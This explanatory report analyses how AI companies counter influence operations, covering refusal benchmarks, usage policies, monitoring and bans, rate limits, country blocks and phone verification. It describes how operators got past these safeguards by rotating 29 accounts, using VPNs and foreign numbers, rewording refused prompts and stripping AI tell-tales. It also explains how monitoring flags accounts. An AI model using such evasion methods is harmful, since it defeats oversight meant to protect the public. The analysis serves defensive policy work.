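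Those numbers have limitations. In each half of the test, 100 of the 1,100 prompts asked only for the profile of a left-wing or right-wing resident of some town and included no false claim. One of the four claims about politicians was that they had approved a nuclear power station. Without information about the operation, a model would have no apparent reason to refuse such prompts. All 13 models are also long out of date.

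*InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 newer models in July 2026, using claims from real Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-linked sources. An automated system collected about a million items a week, picked out claims that would do serious harm if people believed them, and dropped any that a fact-check had rated true. The researchers then asked each model for social media content supporting a claim, in four ways ranging from a bare request to an elaborate cover story. They never mentioned an influence operation or the claim's source in the prompts.

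Another model judged the answers and agreed with human reviewers 92.3 per cent of the time. An answer counted as compliance if it kept the claim at full strength or made it worse. Compliance ranged from 9 per cent to almost 91 per cent. The bare request worked best overall, so operators may gain little from adding an elaborate story.

In Musser's model, a post costs $0.44 to write by hand and about $0.13 with a language model. If a refusal wastes as much time as a bad draft, dividing $0.13 by the compliance rate gives the rough cost of a usable post.

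| Model | Compliance, from Quelle and colleagues | Estimated cost of a usable post |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.0% | $1.44 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13.2% | $0.98 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5% | $0.29 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.7% | $0.21 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 66.6% | $0.20 |
| Ministral 14B | 90.7% | $0.14 |

On these assumptions, writing by hand becomes cheaper than using a language model once compliance falls below about 30 per cent. Both Claude models are well below that level, and the OpenAI model is above it. So if every model refused as often as the Claude models, using one could in principle cost more than writing by hand.

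The estimates for the Claude models are probably too high, though, because a person can spot a refusal in seconds and an operator soon learns which requests work. Refusals also matter less to an operation that doesn't check its text. On the earlier assumptions, a 9 per cent compliance rate would raise the cost of LKM's unchecked articles from about $735 to roughly $8,200, still far below the $134,000 for human writers. The program would have to filter out the refusals, or LKM's sites would publish them.

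A model's low compliance rate may not carry over to its successor. Quelle and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 complied more than four times as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.8, which complied about 3 per cent of the time. They tested the models without web search and through a service for developers, so the consumer apps may behave differently.

### NewsGuard's audits

NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sources, tests whether chatbots repeat false claims that are already spreading. Its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* describes three prompts for each claim: a neutral question, a prompt worded as if the claim were true, and a prompt written as if by someone who wants to spread it. Only the third resembles a request from someone running an influence operation.

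Chatbots declined to answer 31 per cent of prompts in August 2024 and none in August 2025, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). Over the same year, the share of answers that repeated a false claim rose from 18 to 35 per cent. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put that share at just over 28 per cent in January 2026.

NewsGuard attributes this to chatbots gaining web search, which is a simpler explanation than a collapse of refusal training. Earlier models had often declined to answer because the events were more recent than their training data, while newer ones looked the claim up and sometimes relied on a bad source. That is a serious problem for readers, but it is weak evidence of whether a model will help someone it recognises as a propagandist.

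NewsGuard's *Mistral Repeats State-Sponsored Disinformation Half the Time When Prompted* (2026) tested Le Chat, Mistral's chatbot, in French on ten false claims about the war in Iran and reports results for each type of prompt. Le Chat repeated one of the ten claims in answer to neutral questions, seven when the question assumed the claim was true, and nine when the prompt imitated a malicious user. It often answered neutral questions correctly but still wrote the false version for users who wanted it. Ten claims is a small sample, but the difference between prompt types is large.

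NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) put 30 questions about recent Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods to popular chatbots, which did surprisingly well. This result may not apply to influence operations, because NPR tested how chatbots answer questions, and the people running these operations mostly want chatbots to write.

### Pictures of politicians

A rule against images of real politicians is easier to apply than a rule against propaganda, because the request usually contains a name or a photograph and the rule doesn't depend on what the user will do with the picture. In the month before the November 2024 US election, ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images of Donald Trump, Kamala Harris, their running mates and President Biden, by OpenAI's own count.

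The refusal count shows that the rule was in force and that many people triggered it, but not how many of them were running influence operations. Most were probably ordinary users who wanted a joke or an illustration, and one person could account for several refusals.

The rule also covered only pictures of recognisable politicians. In an earlier test by Logically AI, cited by Williams and colleagues, three image generators accepted more than 85 per cent of prompts on political themes in the United States, Britain and India. The British prompts were about crime, immigration and civil unrest, and a picture of a riot can be convincing without showing a politician.

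Operators can also get images in other ways. One meme in the Takaichi campaign showed her at a supposed secret meeting with a Japanese nationalist group. According to OpenAI, someone had edited her into an existing photograph of the group's representative, which people could do long before AI. A Pixiv account in the campaign labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated, and they do not appear to have come from OpenAI's models. In Bangladesh, the pro-Awami League operator had Claude write at least 1,500 image prompts. Claude could not generate images, so Anthropic thinks the operator probably used the prompts with other companies' models.

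A ban on depicting politicians also blocks satire and much ordinary political illustration. When OpenAI released a new image generator in ChatGPT in March 2025, it stopped blocking adult public figures as a group and let them opt out instead, but kept its bans on hateful imagery and other harmful content. The model then had to judge what a picture shows rather than who is in it, which is fairer to satirists but requires more judgement.

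### What refusals gain and what they cost

Refusals help most when a request would put a particular person in danger. The Central African operator wanted Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator used claims from anonymous sources instead. A China-based operator trying to recruit informants among Uyghurs in Syria asked for help with covert interrogation and creating fake personas in bulk. Anthropic reports that Claude declined several such requests. Both operations continued, but without some of the most dangerous material they had asked for.

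The effect of the time lost to refusals is harder to estimate. The delay should matter most to people who lack the skill or patience to look for a workaround, but nobody seems to have measured how long real operators spend rewording refused prompts. Published cases also overrepresent persistent operators, because someone who gave up after one refusal would leave a lab little to report. Refusals may therefore deter more people than the takedown reports suggest.

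A refused request can also help investigators. Someone who asks for a plan to discredit a politician reveals an intention that a translation request would hide, and repeated attempts to reword the refused request make the account more suspicious. This benefit is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says that a refusal started the Takaichi or the Malaysian investigation.

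But refusal training also hinders people with honest reasons to write about politics. Quelle and colleagues tested whether the models that resisted propaganda would write posts about harmless political claims. Many of the safer models had scored well partly because they avoided political content in general, so they would be of little help to a campaign volunteer.

Refusals can also be uneven. In the 2024 test by Williams and colleagues, the three models that refused most often were much more likely to decline when the prompt asked for a right-wing voice. They also refused more often when the target was a woman or a Labour member, and most often when the target was both. Some models also refused harmless questions about the election, but Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 Pro did not.

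Factual writing can trigger refusals too. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tested models mostly on Wikipedia articles and found that they refused some requests, citing content policy, misinformation or legal risk. One model refused the article "Tech bro", which has a section on political influence and support for Trump. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), some models refused to edit posts by real people that contained hateful or offensive language. Offensive language is a poor sign of an influence operation, because an operator can easily keep posts polite.

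A developer's politics can also determine what a model refuses. Quelle and colleagues tested Chinese-made models on factually sound criticism of China. All the models except Z.ai's GLM 5.2 complied 55 to 78 percentage points less often than they did with comparable harmless claims. These models would therefore be less likely to help someone document abuses in Xinjiang. A high refusal rate on political topics can be a sign of either censorship or safety.

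Models can also write the post but weaken its claim. GPT-5.6 Sol removed most or all of the harmful part in 35.4 per cent of its answers and never made a claim worse, while the Ministral models added invented details to more than 60 per cent of theirs. An honest user can still work from a softened draft, but an operator has to put the claim back. That may take only one more instruction, such as the Russian state-media user's request that Claude drop its caveats.

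## Usage policies, monitoring and bans

An influence operator breaks the AI company's usage policy, which customers accept when they sign up, even if the model complies with every request. The company can close the account for that violation, but the policy has no effect until somebody notices the account.

### What the companies forbid

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has the most detailed rules on influence operations. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy* on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. Users may not run fake personas, accounts or news outlets to mislead people about where a message comes from or how many people agree with it. They also may not hide who sponsors a political message, spread it through outlets that only look independent, or build or sell software for such campaigns.

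OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit much of the same conduct by forbidding "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation". They also forbid political campaigning. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* bar anyone from using the company's products to produce campaign messages at scale, even honest ones. A campaign may still use ChatGPT to draft a speech or an internal memo.

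Anthropic used to have a rule similar to OpenAI's. In 2024 it prohibited all campaigning and lobbying (*U.S. elections readiness*, 2024), but by April 2026 it counted creating campaign content as a legitimate request (*An update on our election safeguards*, 2026). OpenAI's rule is easier to enforce because the company can ban someone for bulk political posts without proving deception. Anthropic has to find evidence of deception, which often lies outside the chat. Under OpenAI's rule, though, a volunteer who openly writes 200 posts for a candidate can also lose their account.

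Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids trying to deceive people by impersonating someone, making misleading claims about democratic processes, or passing off AI-generated content as purely human work. It has no clause on fake accounts or hidden sponsors.

Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* is about as strict on paper, but Llama is an open-weight model, so Meta has no account to close. In its policy for Llama 3, Meta asks people to report violations. ConductAtlas notes that when customers use Meta's models through another company's servers, Meta does not receive their prompts or the answers either. Meta could in theory sue an operator for breaking the licence, but it would first have to identify the operator.

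| Conduct | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta (Llama 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake accounts posing as ordinary citizens | Forbidden | Forbidden | Covered by a general rule on deception | Forbidden as false engagement |
| Hiding who sponsors a message | Covered by a general rule on deceit | Forbidden | Covered by a general rule on deception | Covered by a general rule on deception |
| Honest campaign posts in bulk | Forbidden | Allowed | No specific rule | No specific rule |
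| Opening a new account after a ban | Covered by a rule on evading safeguards | Forbidden | Covered by a rule on evading abuse protections | No account to ban |

All four policies give a company grounds to act against a network like LKM's, so differences in enforcement probably matter more than differences in wording. Companies used to disclose very little about enforcement. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) found that all ten leading developers it examined published their rules, but only three disclosed how they enforced them and only two gave users any justification for enforcement decisions.

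### From a flagged prompt to a ban

OpenAI once tried to check customers in advance. According to its published list of policy changes, in February 2021 it banned programs that generate tweets, and until November 2022 it required developers to register their applications. It then replaced registration with automated and manual monitoring, three weeks before it launched ChatGPT. Anthropic and Google also rely on monitoring.

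Monitoring usually starts with classifiers, which screen far more conversations than people could read. Like a strict refusal rule, they flag far more ordinary users than operators. At the rates in the refusal example, a classifier would flag 90 per cent of operators and 1 per cent of everyone else. If it screened a million accounts, 100 of them run by operators, it would flag 90 of those and about 10,000 belonging to ordinary users.

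The company can catch fewer innocent users by waiting for other signs. If it acts only on accounts that also show a second sign, equally accurate and unrelated to the first, it is left with 81 operators and about 100 innocent users. Requiring a third sign leaves 73 operators and one innocent user. These numbers are invented, and real signs overlap, so a marketing agency that writes in bulk for several clients could easily show three at once. Still, the arithmetic explains why OpenAI looks for patterns of behaviour instead of judging single prompts.

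Anthropic calls such patterns behavioural signatures. The fixed batches that the Bangladeshi and Kenyan operators requested are clear examples. Someone who types a different request each day leaves much less of a pattern to match.

Human investigators then read the conversations, compare the output with public posts and try to work out who is behind the account. The users at Iranian propaganda institutions had hidden their location with VPNs and foreign phone numbers, but they repeatedly named their employers in conversation and produced documents with official footers. A company can ban an account without knowing who is behind it, but knowing helps it find the same organisation's other accounts.

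Of the nine influence cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report, seven came from the company's own detection or investigations and two from outside tips. Anthropic chose which cases to publish, so the proportion may be different among all its bans.

Besides banning users, Anthropic can warn them, slow their access or suspend them. Google notifies users of confirmed violations and may restrict their whole Google account after repeated ones. That could be a severe penalty for some operators. The Bangladeshi operator, for example, stored videos in Google Drive and scheduled them on YouTube, although Anthropic, not Google, banned him.

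After a ban, investigators turn what they learned into new detection rules, so the same behaviour from another account triggers an alert. Anthropic reports doing this in most of its influence cases, but it doesn't report how often the new rules have caught anyone.

In Anthropic's published tests, which used simulated conversations to imitate an influence operation step by step, Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94 per cent of the time and Sonnet 4.6 90 per cent. The tests scored only the models' answers and did not measure whether anyone would have noticed the account.

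### The Central African radio station

Anthropic learned of an operation in the Central African Republic because INPACT, the group behind the project All Eyes on Wagner, had obtained subscription invoices. The invoices, from April and May 2026, were for basic ChatGPT and Claude plans that each cost a little over €20 a month. The billing address was a building of tourist flats in Madrid. One invoice carried the name of a Frenchman who had worked at the embassy in Bangui and whom Russian-linked media had smeared.

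All Eyes on Wagner's *The SVR arms Politology with ChatGPT and Claude* (2026) traces email addresses on the invoices to Artur Tevosyan, whom it identifies as a coordinator for Politology. Politology was formerly the influence arm of the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company. Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, took control of it in December 2023.

The investigators told both companies. OpenAI linked the subscriptions to a group of ChatGPT accounts, some already inactive, and suspended them. Their users had mostly translated and summarised press coverage. Anthropic was still investigating when the article appeared in July. The company included the case in its September report.

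Anthropic describes the operator's daily work for Radio Lengo Songo, a station in Bangui that Wagner founded in 2017, but doesn't say how many articles or scripts he produced before the ban. He told Claude to work pro-Russian and anti-French talking points into stories and to avoid formatting that would look AI-generated. He also used it to write contracts requiring staff to be loyal to Russia and to the president of the Central African Republic, to score employees' articles, and to recommend whom to fire. He also forged documents from the Gendarmerie and the Ministry of Defence.

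Local news outlets repeated the station's material, and Anthropic put the operation in Category Four on the Breakout Scale, the highest rating in its September report. Anthropic's own monitoring had not been the first to find this operation, which had the widest rated reach in the report.

All Eyes on Wagner points out that requests for translations and summaries are unlikely to trigger any safeguard. This is a good explanation for the ChatGPT accounts, but a less convincing one for the Claude account, whose user was openly planting talking points and forging government documents.

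When he was banned, the operator lost his account and anything he had stored only there. That was probably not much, because Anthropic concluded from his reused templates that he did most of the planning outside Claude. The radio station kept its frequency, its staff and its links to Russian state media. Tevosyan had run a translation business in Paris, so he could presumably do some of the work himself, though more slowly.

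Politology could also afford to pay people. Leaked documents described in All Eyes on Wagner's *Manufacturing enemies* (2026) show a budget of about $1.5 million for influence work in the country from January to October 2024, or roughly $150,000 a month. Two €20 monthly subscriptions would be about 0.03 per cent of that monthly budget. The same documents list 39 articles in African media about a single detained aid consultant, which cost $22,750 in total, or $583 each.

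The tip had one advantage over ordinary monitoring because it reached both Anthropic and OpenAI. An operator who loses only Claude can carry on with ChatGPT the same day, but this one lost access to both within a few months at most.

### The UAE doctrine file

Anthropic found the operation against the Muslim Brotherhood through its own investigations. The operator ran an AI persona called "Deadshot" on a private platform and used Claude to produce the text. A language model doesn't normally remember earlier sessions, so the platform gave Claude the same master file of instructions each time. The file set out the mission and named senior officials of the United Arab Emirates as the intended readers.

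By the time of the ban, the operator had built a network of about 300 fake social media accounts and set up a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss one. He had also compiled profiles of journalists and 18 members of the European Parliament, and dossiers on UN investigators who had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan.

The operator also wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, and the ban came too late to prevent this. Anthropic's summary of trends describes ghost-written testimony delivered in a live session, but its account of the case says the company could not confirm that the testimony reached its audience.

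The account lasted for hundreds of sessions, which is surprising because its instruction file stated its purpose openly. A careful reading of a single session should have been enough to detect it. Repetition alone is not suspicious, since any business that builds a product on Claude may send the same instructions with every request. Anthropic doesn't say what first drew its attention to the account, or when.

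The file would be easy to recognise if the operator reused it with a new Claude account, but he could have another model reword it in minutes. Anthropic has also built detections around his behaviour, so he would still have to guess which other habits had given him away.

The ban probably destroyed even less of this operation than of the Central African one. The operator kept the persona and its instructions on his own platform, so he could connect them to a different model. The 300 social media accounts stayed up unless the platforms removed them, and Anthropic shared indicators to help them do so.

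### "Stop News" comes back

The Russian operation "Stop News" is the clearest published example of a return after a ban. OpenAI banned its accounts and exposed it in October 2024. A year later, OpenAI reported banning more accounts from the operation, which was still using websites that posed as news outlets in Africa and Britain.

The operators had changed some of their methods. The original operation had used an unusually large number of AI-generated images, but the new accounts rarely asked for any. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, had noticed the same drop after Meta and OpenAI published their reports. This suggests that publicity had made the images a liability. The ban may also have contributed, but it happened at about the same time, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the publicity.

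The operators put more effort into video. They gave ChatGPT a long Russian text, asked for a short news script, had it translated into French, and then asked for a description and hashtags to help people find the video. For the most elaborate videos, they split the Russian script into two-sentence pieces and asked ChatGPT to write a video prompt for each. They seem to have used these prompts with other companies' models. An AI-generated newsreader, apparently also made elsewhere, read some of the scripts.

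One caption contained a French spelling mistake that was not in ChatGPT's translation. OpenAI thinks that someone transcribed the caption from the audio and that nobody with good French checked it.

The new videos had a modest audience. The TikTok and YouTube channels with the newsreader had about 1,900 followers each, and YouTube showed about 255,000 views across 50 videos. The main X account for Africa had 172 followers and never got more than four retweets on a post. OpenAI lowered the operation's rating from Category Three to Category Two because the earlier rating had been too high, not because of the ban. Researchers had found that the operation's supposed partnerships with British websites were probably fake.

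The first ban therefore didn't end the operation, and it may have pushed the operators towards using more tools. It is unclear how long the ban interrupted them. The newsreader was on TikTok by January 2025, about three months after the first report, but OpenAI doesn't say when the new ChatGPT accounts opened or how much they produced.

A network can also keep operating without returning to the same model. OpenAI banned accounts from an operation it called "Nine—emdash Line", which probably originated in China and posted about the Philippines, Vietnam and Hong Kong. The Philippine news site Philstar later found that part of the network was still active on X. The operators may have switched to another model, written the posts themselves or used a stock of old ones.

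### What a ban costs the operator

Musser's average of $6.84 per ban covers opening a new account but not much rebuilding. The estimates below add the work of restoring what the operator lost and avoiding another ban. They assume staff cost $20 an hour and programmers $50, and that each new account takes an hour to open and set up. They leave out the price of the accounts and any forfeited subscription fee.

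| Type of operator | Work after the ban | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Person typing, with copies of everything | 1 hour for a new account | $20 |
| Person typing, without copies | 1 hour for a new account and 10 hours to recreate instructions and templates | $220 |
| Private platform with its own files | 1 hour for a new account and 4 hours of programming | $220 |
| Automated program using 29 accounts, all banned | 29 hours for new accounts and 16 hours of programming to change the pattern | $1,380 |

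The hours are guesses, but automated operations probably lose more per ban. Their requests follow a fixed pattern, which lets investigators find many accounts at once and forces the operator to change the program. The Bangladeshi operator produced at least 300 false stories. A ban costing $1,380 after every 300 stories would add $4.60 to the cost of each story, more than 50 times the roughly eight cents an unchecked LLM draft would cost.

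This depends on the company finding all 29 accounts together. If it finds only one, the program moves on to the next and the operator loses about $20. Anthropic expects the operator to try again with new accounts.

Commercial operators also have more to lose because a ban on the whole firm interrupts their other paid work, and clients with a deadline may not wait. The company behind "Stop News" also used ChatGPT to write advertisements, including some for unlicensed online gambling, and the Kenyan operator used Claude to promote shops. A police unit has no clients to lose, and its staff still draw their salaries. But "Stop News" came back with both its propaganda and its advertising, so the company evidently withstood the loss of business.

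Operators who type their requests into a chat window are the hardest to deter with bans. Their requests vary, they can resume within an hour, and they may already have been using two companies' models. Bans work better against them as a repeated nuisance than as a one-time penalty, so the company has to keep finding them.

The caution that follows a ban may cost operators more than the ban itself, because it slows down every later draft. Spending an extra minute on each of 12,000 drafts, about the number LKM needed under the earlier assumptions, would take 200 hours and cost $4,000. There is some evidence that operators become more careful. The operators linked to the People's Mojahedin used their AI agents' memory to store lists of banned words and rules for avoiding detection. A scam network that OpenAI banned had tried to remove the long dashes that many readers associate with AI. But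 operators can automate much of this, and a program that deletes dashes adds no time per draft.

Operators who become more cautious are also harder to investigate later. The Iranian users revealed their institutions by talking freely to Claude, and operators who have lost an account for that are unlikely to repeat the mistake. A company could leave an account open for a while to learn more about the people behind it, but it would be helping them in the meantime. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says how it decides whether to do this.

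### How long detection takes

Neither company publishes how long influence operations use its models before it notices them, or how long it then takes to ban them. Dates in the individual cases give rough limits. Anthropic's September report covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

- The former Sputnik Moldova editor spread fabricated claims before the Moldovan election of 28 September 2025. The ban came in December at the earliest, at least two months after the vote.
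- LKM's sites published near-identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other on 11 September 2025. Its account therefore survived for at least another 11 weeks.
- The builders of the Malaysian platform registered the domain for their fake news site on 10 May 2026. They lost their account less than four months later, although they may have started using Claude well before they registered it.

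Neither company publishes how often banned operators return, either. To calculate this, a company would count how many of the operators it banned in a given period came back within, say, six months. OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks by October 2025, but this total includes scams and hacking, and the company doesn't say how many returned. It knew of at least one returning operator besides "Stop News", because its tip to Anthropic about Kenya concerned an operator who had come back to ChatGPT.

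Even a published rate of how often banned operators return would be too low, because a returning operator who behaves differently may look like a new one, and some move to another company's model. OpenAI linked an operation it banned in 2024, which it called "A2Z", to one that Anthropic exposed on Claude the following year. In OpenAI's records alone, that actor would have appeared to have stopped.

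These gaps make it hard to judge whether monitoring is improving. If a company reports more bans, it may be catching operators sooner, or more of them may be using its model, or the same ones may be coming back more often. The median number of days between an operation's first prompt and its ban would be much more informative, and a company could publish it without revealing its detection methods.

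### Innocent users and private conversations

The UAE case shows that it can be hard to tell a deceptive request from an honest one. The operator wrote testimony for the UN under the name of a Sudanese human rights organisation. A real Sudanese organisation might ask Claude for help with almost the same text. It might also have good reasons to use a VPN, share an account among several people and avoid naming its members. A monitoring system that treats these habits as suspicious will flag some of the people that influence operations target.

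OpenAI and Google let users appeal bans. Anthropic tells users that an automatic block doesn't by itself mean they have broken the rules. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reports how many people it has wrongly banned on suspicion of influence work. Appeals also help less during an election, because an account restored after the vote has lost most of its value to a campaign worker.

Stricter detection also means examining more private conversations. Reports on influence operations rely on what users typed to a chatbot, including internal plans and remarks they never meant to publish. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) says the company monitors with "privacy safeguards" and "clear review processes" but does not explain what they are, so it is unclear how strong a suspicion has to be before an employee reads someone's chats.

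Anthropic shares intelligence with authorities where it considers this appropriate, and its investigators sometimes identify users by name or employer. Someone who writes against a violent government under a false name could be in danger if investigators mistook them for an operator and the information reached the wrong people. A company can reduce that risk by requiring several independent signs before anyone reads a conversation or tries to identify its author. In the million-account example, requiring three signs instead of one would spare nearly all of the 10,000 innocent users but let 17 more operators through.

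## Rate limits, country blocks and identity checks

Operators need a new account whenever they lose one, and rate limits mean they may need several at once. Country blocks and identity checks make each account more expensive.

### How many accounts an operation needs

Let V be the number of drafts an operation needs in a day, M the most that one account can produce in a day, and c the price of an account. The number of accounts, rounded up to a whole number, is:

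N = ⌈V / M⌉

The limit adds a cost of N × c. This is a slight overestimate, because the operator would have paid for the first account anyway.

LKM's network needed few drafts a day, probably 67 at most. LKM registered its domains in mid-2025 and kept its Claude account until December at the earliest, so it probably had at least 180 days to produce the 12,000 drafts estimated earlier.

Usage limits differ between plans and change often, so observed traffic per account is a better guide to M. Anthropic gives figures for Chinese AI labs that used fake accounts for distillation (training one model on another model's answers). Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai outside China, had 770,609 exchanges through 273 accounts in ten days, or about 282 per account per day. Alibaba's accounts averaged roughly 850 each per day at the peak of its campaign. At either rate, LKM could have done all its work from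 one account.

API customers pay for what they use, so an extra API account costs mainly the labour of opening it, which is $20 if that takes an hour, as assumed earlier. A subscription adds a monthly fee. CostBench's *OpenAI pricing verification* lists ChatGPT Plus at $20 a month in June 2026, so one account costs $140 over six months, including the labour.

| Limit per account | Accounts LKM would need | Cost with API accounts | Cost with $20 subscriptions for six months |
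|---|---|---|---|
| 100 drafts a day | 1 | $20 | $140 |
| 50 drafts a day | 2 | $40 | $280 |
| 10 drafts a day | 7 | $140 | $980 |
| 5 drafts a day | 14 | $280 | $1,960 |
| 1 draft a day | 67 | $1,340 | $9,380 |

A limit has no effect on LKM until it falls below 67 drafts a day. Below that, LKM would need extra accounts, but the first few cost very little. If nobody checked the articles, LKM could have moved to an open-weight model for a little over $2,000. A limit on subscriptions would have to fall to about five drafts a day to add that much to LKM's costs, and a limit on API accounts would add less than that even at one draft a day.

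A limit of five drafts a day would be very unpopular with ordinary users. Five drafts of the size assumed for LKM come to 32,500 tokens, or roughly 24,000 English words, including any text the user pastes in. Summarizing one long report could use up the day's allowance. Few ordinary users would open 14 accounts to get round the limit, as an influence operation could.

A company could apply low limits only to new accounts, which would bother fewer people. Operators could respond by opening accounts and letting them age before using them. The builders of the Malaysian platform did something similar with their fake X accounts.

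Rate limits also count requests or tokens rather than posts. The Kenyan operator asked for 50 posts at a time, and 50 short posts take about as many tokens as one of LKM's articles. A limit of five requests a day would still allow that operator 250 posts.

### Twenty-nine accounts in Bangladesh

The lone Bangladeshi operator is the clearest case of someone working around usage limits. Anthropic believes he rotated through his 29 Claude accounts to avoid limits and detection.

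His stories accused opponents of the Awami League, which lost power in the 2024 uprising, of being foreign agents or of planning Taliban-style rule. He aimed them at rural supporters with limited literacy, and wrote in internal messages that "no one knows the news is fake". He turned Claude's text into audio and video for Facebook, YouTube and TikTok.

At three stories a batch, the 300 stories Anthropic counted make 100 batches, or three to four per account. So either each account had a very small allowance, or he switched accounts long before he reached the limit. The total is a minimum, though, and Anthropic doesn't say how long the operation ran or what kind of accounts he had.

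The extra accounts probably cost him little. At 50 cents each, 29 phone verifications would come to $14.50, or about five cents for each false story. Opening the accounts would have taken perhaps 29 hours on the earlier assumption, but he only had to do it once unless Anthropic banned them.

The limits may have helped investigators more than they hindered him, because spreading the same fixed requests over 29 accounts gave the company 29 chances to notice them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the accounts in DeepSeek's distillation campaign also stood out, because they shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. An operator can vary the requests and pay for each account separately, but that takes more work than opening the accounts.

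Cutting off the operator's access to Claude would not have stopped the operation immediately, because he had scheduled his YouTube videos weeks or months ahead. New ones could keep appearing after the ban unless YouTube removed them. Anthropic found the videos on several channels but saw no sign that they reached a wider audience.

### Three Iranian operations behind VPNs

Operators at three Iranian propaganda institutions got past Anthropic's country block with foreign phone numbers and VPNs, which make a connection appear to come from another country.

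One of them worked for the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, which has a network of cultural attachés abroad. He said their job was "not to be the narrator, but the director" of a story. He had Claude draft a nine-part plan for influence abroad and detailed arrangements for the Supreme Leader's funeral.

Another operation belonged to a propaganda office that ran a "cognitive warfare" command room from a seminary in Mashhad. Its content factory, called Manjanegh ("Catapult"), employed dozens of activists to repackage the security services' public reports under personas with no visible link to them. It also paid to promote this content on more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms.

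Anthropic linked the third operation to a director-level official at the Bina Cultural Observatory. This user wrote messages in the voice of a spokesperson for the Revolutionary Guards. During the 2026 war with the United States and Israel, the campaign attributed false claims to American research institutions such as Brookings and RAND.

Getting around the country block can't have cost any of them much. If a VPN costs $10 a month and a foreign number less than a dollar, each user would have paid about $60 over six months. An institution that can pay to promote its posts on 100 channels can afford that. The block did not keep the activity small either, since Anthropic put the combined activity in Category Three on the Breakout Scale.

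Other would-be operators may have given up when they were blocked, and Anthropic would have no record of them. Still, the pattern extends beyond Iran. OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) describes a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China.

A country block makes it easier to justify a ban. According to Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026), Anthropic's listed reasons for banning users include opening an account from an unsupported location. The company can therefore remove someone in Mashhad without proving that their posts were deceptive.

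But the block also gives every user in Iran a reason to hide their location, even those with nothing else to hide, so an investigator learns very little from seeing a VPN. If these three users had never named an employer, they might have been much harder to place.

### The price of a phone number

Most online services text a code to a new user's phone, on the assumption that a real person will have only one or two numbers. Vendors in an underground market get around this by keeping thousands of SIM cards or virtual numbers, receiving the codes and passing them on to paying customers.

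*Mapping the online manipulation economy*, published in Science in December 2025, introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI), which covers these prices in 197 countries and on more than 500 platforms. The index draws its data daily from some of the largest vendors. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives national averages for the year to July 2025. The last column of this table applies those averages to the Bangladeshi operator's 29 accounts.

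| Country of the phone number | Average price of one verification | Cost of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | $0.08 | $2.32 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $2.90 |
| United States | $0.26 | $7.54 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $93.96 |
| Japan | $4.93 | $142.97 |

These averages cover all kinds of platforms, so a code for an AI service may cost more or less. COTSI's *Methodology* lists OpenAI in the index but gives no separate price for it. It puts the typical price across all services at about 50 cents. Jon Roozenbeek, a researcher on the index, told The Jerusalem Post that the costs were "absolutely trivial".

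The advertised price can understate the cost of a working account, because many numbers don't work. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's numbers worked 21 per cent of the time and another's more than 90 per cent. If a buyer paid the average American price for every attempt, a working account would cost about $1.24 from the unreliable vendor and at most 29 cents from the reliable one.

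Much of the difference comes from the type of number. Virtual numbers are cheap, but platforms recognise and block many of them. A physical SIM from an ordinary phone company looks like any other customer's. If an AI company accepted only physical SIMs, the price of an account would rise, but probably by no more than a few dollars.

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo identification. They argue that stricter SIM regulation elsewhere would discourage online manipulation. In April 2025 the United Kingdom became the first European country to pass a law against SIM farms.

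National rules like these should work better for messaging apps than for AI services. On Telegram and WhatsApp, other users can see which country a number comes from, so an operator who wants to pass as a local needs a local number. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the price of a verification rose by an average of 12 per cent on Telegram and 15 per cent on WhatsApp. The researchers found no link between elections and prices for Facebook or Instagram.

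An account with an AI company resembles a Facebook account in that people who read the finished post can't see the phone number used to register. An operator targeting Japan can therefore use a British number instead of a Japanese one and save almost $5. Tighter rules in one country will do little unless AI companies treat numbers from countries where they are cheap with more suspicion, which would inconvenience everyone who lives there.

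### What a funded organisation can obtain

The distillation campaigns suggest how many accounts a determined organisation can get. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had sent Claude more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is more than 1,300 times the number of drafts LKM needed. At 50 cents each, verifying all 24,000 accounts by phone would have cost about $12,000.

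Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the labs went through resellers. These companies open many accounts under false identities and sell access to them. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Anthropic found that whenever it banned one account, another replaced it. Even if each account were limited to one draft a day, a network of that size could have produced everything LKM needed in a day.

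Larger bans do not seem to have made much difference. When Anthropic later removed a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

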